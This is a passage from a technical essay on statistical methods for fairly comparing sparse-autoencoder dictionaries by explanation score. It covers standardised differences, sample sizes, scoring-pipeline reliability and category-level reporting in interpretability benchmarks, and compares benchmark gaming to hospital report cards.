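The standard error is the typical error from scoring a sample instead of the whole dictionary. For single-token features it is √(0.2²/20 + 0.2²/80) = 0.05. Most of the sum under the square root comes from the smaller sample. If A had only five single-token features, the standard error would be about 0.09, and scoring more features from B would barely reduce it, so the overlap check has to be based on the smallest cell of the table.

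With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the standardised difference and its standard error are

$$D=\sum_k w_k(\bar a_k-\bar b_k), \qquad SE(D)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\left(\frac{\sigma_{A,k}^2}{n_{A,k}}+\frac{\sigma_{B,k}^2}{n_{B,k}}\right)}$$

Equal weights give a difference of 0.075, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.144. If the researchers instead score 50 features of each kind from each dictionary, still 100 per method, the standard error falls to 0.028 and the interval narrows to between 0.02 and 0.13. To find 50 single-token features in A, where they make up a fifth of the sample, the researchers would have to sort about 250 features, which is easy with a simple token count.

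An interval around the unadjusted gap allows for sampling error but not for the difference in feature mix, so it would not have revealed the problem. The gap is −0.09 with a standard error of about 0.032, which gives an interval from −0.15 to −0.03 and seems to establish B's lead.

The formula works poorly for small categories with skewed scores. Scores can't exceed 1, so a category with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 must consist mostly of perfect scores and a few very bad ones. A sample of 20 could easily contain none of the bad ones. Bootstrapping (resampling the features within each category many times and recalculating the difference each time) handles skewed scores better, but it can't account for bad scores missing from the sample.

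### Features that are not independent

The formula also assumes that the features are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a language-model reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 if the calculation allowed for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the comparison between A and B with 50 features per category, the real standard error would be between 0.047 and 0.071, and A's lead would no longer be clear.

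The test passages for one feature form a group because they share an explanation, so a bootstrap should resample whole features, not passages. Features can form groups too, such as near-duplicates or features from the same layer. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates grouped and paired comparisons.

The largest group of features is the whole dictionary. If researchers train only one dictionary per method, the interval describes those two dictionaries, however many features they score. To make a claim about the training methods, they need to train several dictionaries with each method and treat each run as the unit of analysis.

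### When one method has no features in a category

If none of 100 randomly sampled features belongs to a category, that category could still make up as much as about 3% of the dictionary. It is best to sort more features until some turn up. Merging the category with another is reasonable only if features in the two are about equally hard to explain. Otherwise, the merged category hides a difference in the mix of features within it.

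If the dictionary really has none, no weighting can produce a fair score for the missing category. Researchers can compare the methods on the categories they share and state how much of each dictionary that covers. They can also calculate bounds. Suppose A and B differ by 0.075 on the categories they share, and a further category has 10% of the weight. A scores 0.70 there and B has no features. B's missing score could plausibly lie anywhere from chance level, 0.5, to a perfect 1, so the overall difference lies between

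$$0.9\cdot 0.075+0.1\,(0.70-1)\approx 0.04 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\cdot 0.075+0.1\,(0.70-0.5)\approx 0.09$$

A stays ahead in either case, before allowing for sampling error. If the missing category had 30% of the weight, the bounds would be −0.04 and 0.11, so either could be ahead.

### How many features to score

Miller gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference $\delta$. For two separate samples with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it becomes

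$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, $n$ is about 250 features per method in that one category. The requirement rises steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Standard deviation | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.02 | To detect 0.01 |
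|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63 | 390 | 1,600 |
| 0.14 | 120 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 0.20 | 250 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 0.30 | 570 | 3,500 | 14,000 |

Studies often score 100 features per method. Even if all 100 belonged to one category, a study would have only about a 42% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two methods, given a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 features per method in the category, the chance would be 24%. The estimated difference would also have to reach 0.078 to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate a true lead of 0.05 by more than half.

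Testing the standardised difference takes fewer features than testing each category separately. With equal weights and equal category sizes, 250 features per method in total are enough to detect an overall difference of 0.05. Detecting that difference in each of five categories would take 1,250 per method. Five separate tests also have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. A stricter threshold of 1% for each test would prevent most false positives, but it raises the number of features needed per category from 250 to about 370.

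Scoring both explainers on the same features reduces the number of features needed, because researchers can analyse the difference between the two scores for each feature. Only the variation in those differences then contributes to the uncertainty, and the required number becomes $n(1-\rho)$ instead of $n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the explainers' scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves the requirement from 250 features to about 125.

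### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights affects not only the size of A's lead but also how certain it is:

| Weight on single-token features | A − B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (A's mix) | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| 80% (B's mix) | 0.060 | 0.041 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

If each method led in one category, the table would show the weight at which the ranking changes. That is usually more informative than a ranking at any single weight.

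**Equal weights** treat every category as equally important. They are easy to understand but depend on how the researchers defined the categories. Splitting contextual features into two categories would raise their combined weight from a half to two thirds.

**Weighting by number of features** suits a reader who will pick features at random. It gives a lot of influence to any concept that a dictionary represents many times. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 of the features (14%) had the label "plural nouns".

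Suppose a new explainer scores 0.10 higher than the old one on those 101 features and 0.01 lower on all the others. Its average score is 0.005 higher than the old one's if every feature counts equally, but nearly 0.01 lower if every label counts equally. Counting the 101 features as one would probably give them too little weight, because they come from different layers and from both models, and the experts noted that some respond mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

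The 14% is also a poor estimate of how common such features are in a dictionary. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced how models choose between singular and plural verbs. They selected the features with the largest effect on that choice and labelled them to describe the mechanism. A feature for plural nouns was therefore much more likely to enter the collection than one for, say, chemistry. The common labels fit this explanation. Of the 15 most frequent, 13 concern singular or plural words, and these cover 307 of the 722 features. The other two are "she" and "he", which probably come from another task in the same work, about gender and professions. McCann acknowledges that the exact figures are specific to this collection. (The counts given for the two models, 470 and 277, also don't add up to 722.)

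McCann's main concern is that a shared label doesn't identify a feature. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features. Detection can't reveal this problem because two features with the same label and the same activity get the same score. McCann proposes a test in which the judge sees one passage that activates only the feature being tested and another that activates only a similar feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

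A proposal that takes less work is to divide each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This is unsuitable for comparing methods because that number depends on how many features the researchers labelled. Labelling twice as many features could halve a dictionary's score even if its explanations stayed the same.

**Weights by activity** suit a reader who wants to understand what the model is doing on typical text. Zhang and Wang's activity-weighted mean is an example. **Weights by effect on output** suit someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure the effect by setting a feature to zero and recording the change in some output measure $m$, such as the log probability of the right word. Doing this for every feature is slow, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with a gradient:

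$$\text{effect of feature } i \;\approx\; -\,f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

One backward pass through the model approximates the effects of all features at once. The approximation is generally good, but it underestimates effects in early layers, where a version that needs more compute was used.

Weighting features by their effect could raise or lower a dictionary's average score, depending on which output the effect is measured on. In the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, people rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, the 30 features with the largest effect on a verb-agreement task averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on a profession-classification task averaged 81.5. Delisle and Tan ranked features by their effect on predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and in most of their models the top-ranked features were harder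 to explain than random ones.

Both activity and effect can concentrate the weight on very few features. If one feature out of 100 has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the weighted mean is only about as precise as a plain mean of four features:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{0.5^2+99\,(0.5/99)^2}\approx 4$$

Weighting categories by activity or effect, then taking an unweighted mean within each category, avoids much of this loss. The result still gives more weight to important categories, but it now counts all features within a category equally.

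### Regression and mixed models

A regression can reproduce the table for A and B and also include continuous measures such as nonlocality. Let $M_i$ be 1 for A's features and 0 for B's, and let $C_i$ be 1 for contextual features and 0 for single-token ones:

$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_1M_i+\beta_2C_i+\beta_3M_iC_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The estimates are 0.90 for $\beta_0$, 0.05 for $\beta_1$, −0.30 for $\beta_2$ and 0.05 for $\beta_3$. The method-by-category term, $\beta_3$, measures how much larger A's lead is on contextual features. Its standard error is 0.07, so the data don't establish that the leads differ. The standardised difference with equal weights is $\beta_1+0.5\beta_3=0.075$, as before.

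Many analysts would leave out the method-by-category term and report a single coefficient for the method. That coefficient weights the gap in each category in proportion to $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$. Here this quantity is 16 for both categories, so the weights are equal. If B had 50 features of each kind, contextual features would get 68% of the weight and the reported lead would be 0.084. If a category were empty, the regression would still produce a coefficient without warning, on the assumption that the gap there is the same as elsewhere.

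For pass-or-fail scores, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the categories in a similar way. It works best if the odds ratio between the methods is the same in every category, and it can miss real differences when each method leads in some categories.

Mixed models add random effects for features, layers or scoring runs, which they treat as draws from a common bell-shaped distribution. They handle repeated scores of the same feature properly, and they stabilise small categories by pulling their means towards the overall pattern. If true category means vary around that pattern with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of a category with five features moves about three quarters of the way towards it. This adjustment is sensible for a category that differs only by chance, but it could hide one that is unusually hard to explain.

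### Matched features and item response models

Researchers comparing two dictionaries can pair each feature in one with a similar feature in the other, judging similarity by direction or by activity on the same text, and then analyse the score differences within pairs. This method needs no categories and gains precision in the same way as a shared feature set. It assumes that paired features represent the same thing, and the result applies only to features that have a partner.

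Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the probability that explainer $j$ succeeds on feature $i$ depends only on ability $\theta_j$ minus difficulty $b_i$:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

An explainer with an ability of 1 succeeds on 73% of features of difficulty 0, and one with an ability of 0 succeeds on 50%. On features of difficulty −3, the rates are 98% and 95%. The same advantage in ability therefore produces a gap of 23 percentage points on the harder features but only 3 on the easier ones, and someone comparing raw scores would mistake this change for a real difference between categories.

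The model assumes that one ranking of explainers holds for every kind of feature. *FIND* contradicts this, since the agent did better than the fixed examples on relations and worse on entities. Treating each passage as a separate question would again overstate the evidence. Detection also needs an extra term for guessing.

Item response theory can't separate a method's ability from the difficulty of its features if each method has its own features, because adding 1 to the method's ability and to the difficulty of all its features leaves every prediction unchanged. Running the same explainers on both dictionaries puts their features on a common scale of difficulty. But the difference in average difficulty still includes the effect of having a different mix of feature kinds, so the researchers would still need to sort the features into categories.

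### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

All these methods assume that a feature's score mostly reflects the feature and its explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the scoring pipeline at a time and measuring how much the scores changed. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with all four standard scores, and varied:

- the corpus, using four collections of text
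- the draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 most strongly activating passages they used, in five versions
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the phrasing, using the original explanation and three paraphrases
- the architecture of the autoencoder, using three types

For the first four, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The correlation is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

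| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Phrasing | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
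| Phrasing | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Scores are mostly stable under paraphrase, except in fuzzing, but not when new passages are drawn. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that explanations are similar is therefore no substitute for repeating the scoring. A low value for the corpus is less worrying, because a feature can genuinely behave differently in program code and in encyclopedia articles. Fuzzing also had means of only 0.51 to 0.57, which left little difference between features to detect.

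Averages can still be compared when the scores for single features are unreliable. On Pythia, detection has a reliability of only 0.18 across draws, but its mean stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. The standard deviation in the formulas above already includes random scoring noise, and scoring more features averages that noise out more efficiently than scoring the same features repeatedly. At a reliability of 0.18, scoring each feature in five draws cuts the variance of the mean to about 34% of its original value, while scoring five times as many features once cuts it to 20%. Repeated scoring is therefore useful mainly for categories with no more features to score.

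Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance in scores, in percent:

| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
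| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The four pipeline choices together outweigh the architecture in every row. The exact shares are less certain, because the main text gives somewhat different percentages, such as 11% instead of 15% for architecture in detection on Apertus. Each row also adds up to about 100% without including differences between features, although the statistical model has a term for them. The experiments only partly overlap, and they cover one scorer and one layer per model.

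The difference between architectures was not always negligible. On Apertus, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 on detection and the Matryoshka dictionary 0.62, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. But the same BatchTopK dictionary, with the same explainer and scorer, averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, a drop as large as the gap between the architectures. Each experiment drew its own features, so the drop may come from the different selection.

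The averages for the five draws show a more serious problem:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, but these means are not stable. With over 150 features per draw, independent sampling would move the simulation mean by only about 0.02. The two models have different features, yet their averages are nearly the same in each draw. Something common to all features must have changed between draws, perhaps because the same random seed picked passages of the same rank for every feature. If so, this procedure accounts for part of the large share of variance due to the draw, and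 that share could be smaller in other pipelines.

Adjusting for the feature mix can't remove a shift like this. If a draw changes every category mean by $c$, the standardised score changes by $c$ too, whatever the weights:

$$\sum_k w_k(\bar a_k+c)=\sum_k w_k\bar a_k+c$$

The shift cancels only if both methods use the same draws and the shift affects them equally. If each method had its own five simulation draws, with shifts as large as those on Pythia, the draws alone would give the difference between the methods a standard error of 0.15. Scoring more features would not reduce this error. For detection, the standard error would be about 0.004.

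Dividing 250 features into five equal categories makes the standard error of each category mean 2.2 times that of the overall mean, so some categories will appear to favour one method by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting any difference. The same check works within categories. If the difference between methods changes sign from one draw to the next, it is not yet evidence that either method is better.

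## Reporting results by category

Interpretability benchmarks usually split their results by model, layer or training method, but rarely by kind of feature. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a dictionary's lead comes from having more features of the kinds that are easier to explain.

### What benchmarks report now

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates over 200 autoencoders of seven architectures on eight metrics. It plots each metric separately, by architecture, dictionary size and number of active features. The separate plots show that Matryoshka autoencoders do best on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstruct the model's activity less accurately than TopK ones.

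Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their eight metrics into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. The same objection applies to one of the eight, the explanation score. It is a plain mean over 1,000 random features, so each kind of feature is weighted by how common it is in that dictionary. They do warn about a similar problem in a chart that averages all the autoencoders with 40 to 200 active features per token. The architectures are spread differently over that range, so the chart is a poor way to compare them.

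*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates the smallest difference that SAEBench's explanation score can detect. Five runs on one dictionary with different random seeds gave a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. By this estimate, if two dictionaries are scored once each, their scores have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. In a smaller test, a dictionary with random weights scored 0.694 and a trained one 0.790, so the useful range is only about 0.1. The 0.016 threshold doesn't account for differences in the mix of features between dictionaries, which would affect the scores in every run.

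Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also consider current benchmarks too noisy to tell improved architectures apart. Their *SynthSAEBench* offers artificial data with known features, which are easy to sort into groups. The reliability study used this data to check another SAEBench metric, which tests whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. The metric failed in a way that a single figure for all the features would have hidden. Its rank correlation with true quality was −0.03 for features that the autoencoders had room to learn and +0.42 for features they had no room to learn, where it should have been near zero.

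In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) give each dictionary a single score without using a language model as a judge. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, such as one about an extremely powerful computer and one about a useless device. For each pair, they find the largest difference in any feature's activity between the two stories and the largest departure of any feature from its usual activity. The score is the sum of the two, minus a penalty based on sparsity.

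This score depends only on the most responsive features, so it is weak evidence of how explainable a typical feature is. Gulko and colleagues support it by showing that it orders 77.3% of dictionary pairs the same way as SAEBench's explanation score, compared with 50% by chance. They tuned the penalty to maximise this agreement, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated. If the feature mix distorts SAEBench's ranking, a score tuned to match that ranking will tend to have the same distortion. Gulko and colleagues split their results by architecture, dictionary size and layer, but not by the kind of subject in the stories.

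### An average over different layers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compare ways of detecting concepts inside a model and of steering its output towards them. Nearly all the methods face the same 500 concepts. The results cover two layers in each of two Gemma models, and each table also has an average column. Two rows of the steering results, on a scale from 0 to 2, show how that column can mislead:

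| Method | 2B model, layer 10 | 2B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |

On the two layers of the smaller model where Wu and colleagues ran both methods, prompting leads full fine-tuning by only 0.039. The averages show a lead of 0.218 because they include prompting's much higher scores on the larger model, where they did not run fine-tuning. Even the comparison on the smaller model is uneven, since fine-tuning covered only the first 20 concepts. The separate columns let readers find and correct most of the distortion, which they couldn't do from the averages alone.

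Wu and colleagues also had a language model label each concept as text, code or maths, but their main tables don't split the scores by these labels. A split between token-level and abstract concepts would be more useful. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automated explanations of autoencoder features. They say these explanations often favour token-level concepts and miss abstract ones, and they partly blame this for the autoencoders' poor results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply arguing that autoencoders can beat simple baselines, reports AxBench ratings separately for several Stack Exchange forums.

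*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) separates two kinds of test. The first measures how well a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task, and the second measures how well it matches features to a known variable in the task. Every method has to find the same variables in the second test. Like a list of known concepts, this avoids differences in feature mix but leaves out all other features. Autoencoder features did no better than single neurons on the second test.

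The first test still averages over circuit sizes. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), its score is the area under a curve that shows how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The choice of sizes therefore affects the score.

### ScopeSAE

Some papers on new methods distinguish between kinds of feature. Delisle and Tan scored the most damaging features separately from random ones, and Wang and colleagues reported the share of high-level features. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected the labels needed for such a split but published only the overall mean.

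Instead of learning from a single layer, ScopeSAE picks, for each token, the layer whose activity matters most for predicting the next token, and learns from the activity there. Zeng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 16,384 features per dictionary, and calculated the explanation score as follows:

1. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and kept the features whose activity exceeded 15 and that had at least four active contexts.
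2. They drew 100 of the remaining features at random.
3. GPT-4o read each feature's strongest contexts, described the feature, labelled what triggers it, and rated how consistent the pattern was from 1 to 5.
4. They averaged the 100 ratings.

ScopeSAE averaged 4.44, ahead of RouteSAE (4.25), Crosscoder (4.16) and TopK (4.15). The filter kept 5,319 of ScopeSAE's features, 2,784 of RouteSAE's and 2,916 of TopK's. Zeng and colleagues call the features that pass "interpretable", although the filter measures only activity.

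GPT-4o sorted the features into four trigger types:

- A: one word or word family
- B: a concept that different words can express
- C: a contextual pattern, such as comparison or contrast
- D: punctuation, numbers, function words, word fragments or noise

The appendices use these labels to show which layers ScopeSAE selects for each type, and to compare GPT-4o's labels with human annotators' labels. The appendices don't report scores by type or the mix of types for each method.

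Without those figures, a reader can conclude only that the features sampled from ScopeSAE's filtered set got higher ratings on average. There are at least two possible explanations. ScopeSAE's sample may have contained a smaller share of type D features. Suppose these average 3.7 and all others 4.7, in both ScopeSAE and TopK. Type D would then need to make up 26% of ScopeSAE's sample and 55% of TopK's to produce the published means. Alternatively, both samples may have had the same mix, with ScopeSAE's features scoring 0.29 higher within every type. Zeng and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that the features themselves have become clearer. A table of scores and counts by type could distinguish the two.

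The mix of feature kinds may well differ between the dictionaries, because they describe different layers. TopK was trained on layer 11, RouteSAE used layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, and ScopeSAE used a spread of layers from 3 to 11.

Chance might also explain ScopeSAE's lead over RouteSAE, since the paper gives no error bars for the ratings. Whole-number ratings with means of 4.44 and 4.25 must have standard deviations of at least 0.50 and 0.43. At those minimums, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.06 to 0.32. If both standard deviations were 0.8, it would be −0.03 to 0.41. ScopeSAE led at every sparsity level tested, which makes chance less likely, but the same difference in the mix of features could also recur at every level.

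A table by trigger type would have its own weaknesses. Type D includes noise, so a feature with no clear pattern could be assigned to it for the same reason it gets a low rating. GPT-4o also assigns the type and the rating in the same reply, so one judgement can influence the other.

The check against human annotators doesn't establish how reliable the type labels are. For 100 features, the annotators assigned 31, 42, 8 and 19 to types A to D, and GPT-4o assigned 33, 38, 6 and 23. Given these totals, the annotators and GPT-4o could have agreed on anywhere from none to 94 of the features. The evidence for the ratings is better, because the two gave identical ratings in 91 of 100 cases.

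### A report that readers can check

A paper that compares dictionaries could report seven things:

1. The rule or prompt that defines the categories, when the researchers fixed it, and how often two labellers agreed
2. The number of features in each dictionary, the number left after each filter, and the number scored
3. The feature mix, before and after filtering
4. The number of features, mean score and interval for each method in each category
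5. One standardised score per method, with its weights
6. The unadjusted mean
7. A file with each feature's category, explanation and scores, including features that the explainer or scorer failed on

The report should also cover the scoring pipeline, including repeated draws of test passages, as van der Ben and colleagues recommend. For the invented dictionaries A and B, the results could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

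| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features drawn | 100 | 100 | |
| Features without a score | 0 | 0 | |
| Single-token share | 20% (13 to 29) | 80% (71 to 87) | −60 points |
| Single-token score | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.94) | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) |
| Contextual share | 80% (71 to 87) | 20% (13 to 29) | 60 points |
| Contextual score | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) |
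| Standardised score, equal weights | 0.825 (0.78 to 0.87) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 0.075 (0.01 to 0.14) |
| Unadjusted mean | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.79) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |

Many users will still want a single number, and leaderboards need one for sorting. The standardised score can be that number if its weights appear next to it. An abstract could read: "With both kinds of feature weighted equally, A scores 0.075 higher than B. B scores 0.09 higher on average for a randomly chosen feature, because 80% of its features respond to a single token, compared with 20% of A's."

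The file of individual scores lets readers try other weights or categories and helps them check their own pipelines. The SAEBench reliability study compared its results with the benchmark's published file for one dictionary and found explanation scores of 0.820 and 0.828, close enough to suggest that the two pipelines work the same way.

### Selective reporting

More categories give researchers more chances to find a flattering result. At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 23% with five independent tests to 64% with 20. Selective reporting could also have changed the ranking in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues compared concept detection methods on four layers. Their own method, ReFT-r1, has the highest score on three layers but drops to 0.869 on the fourth, which puts it third on average. They report all four layers, although leaving out the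 fourth would have made ReFT-r1 the clear winner.

Researchers can prove that they chose the categories, weights and main comparison in advance by publishing them, for example in a dated file in a public code repository. They can still explore other splits afterwards if they label those splits exploratory.

Testing several categories also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. For A and B, the p-values are 0.046 for contextual features and 0.32 for single-token ones. The smaller is above its threshold of 0.025, so neither category's result is significant after correction. The standardised difference has a p-value of 0.034, which needs no correction if the researchers named that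 difference in advance as their main result.

### Gaming and hospital report cards

Developers who know how a benchmark adjusts its scores may try to exploit the adjustment. Hospitals had the same incentive after New York State began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that hospitals had started recording many more risk factors. The recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Green and Wintfeld estimated that changes in recording could explain about 40% of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate. Some hospitals may simply have kept more careful records, but that would also have raised their expected deaths.

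Hospitals can also improve their figures by avoiding patients who are likely to die. In 2003, the economist David Dranove and colleagues compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published report cards, with those in other states. After the report cards began, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in 1998. They found that deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that more patients were leaving the state for surgery. But death rates after surgery leave out patients whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so their study is better evidence on patient selection.

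Dictionary developers could label easy features as hard, much like the change in hospital records. Suppose B's developers move 10 single-token features with that category's average score of 0.90 into the contextual category. B's contextual mean rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and its standardised score from 0.75 to 0.80, although no explanation has improved. Developers could also filter out hard features, which is equivalent to avoiding high-risk patients.

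The unadjusted mean is even easier to game, because a developer can raise it by training a dictionary with more single-token features. Publishing the mix of categories, the filter counts and both kinds of score makes each of these tricks easier to spot. Developers have less room to relabel features if categories are assigned by a rule that outsiders can rerun, such as a count of distinct activating tokens, rather than by the developer's own judgement. Benchmark organisers could also relabel a random sample themselves, much as New York checks hospitals' data against medical records.

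### Small categories and labelling costs

Scores for small categories are noisy, but leaving them out would hide cases where a method may be failing. It is better to publish them with their counts and wide intervals, and not rank methods by them. In ScopeSAE's check against human annotators, GPT-4o labelled only six of 100 features as contextual. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of six ratings would have a margin of error of at least 0.6, three times ScopeSAE's lead over RouteSAE.

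Sampling more features would help. If 6% of RouteSAE's 2,784 filtered features were contextual, there would be about 170 contextual features, and researchers would have to label about 1,700 features to find 100 of them.

A language model can produce 1,700 labels cheaply. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example they generated with GPT-4o-mini. A labelling prompt with several passages is longer, but even at 100 times that price, the labels would cost about $10. Zeng and colleagues could have reported results by trigger type for the 100 features they scored per method without extra labelling, because GPT-4o returned a type with every rating. Human labels cost far more, so researchers can reserve them for checking a sample of the model's labels.
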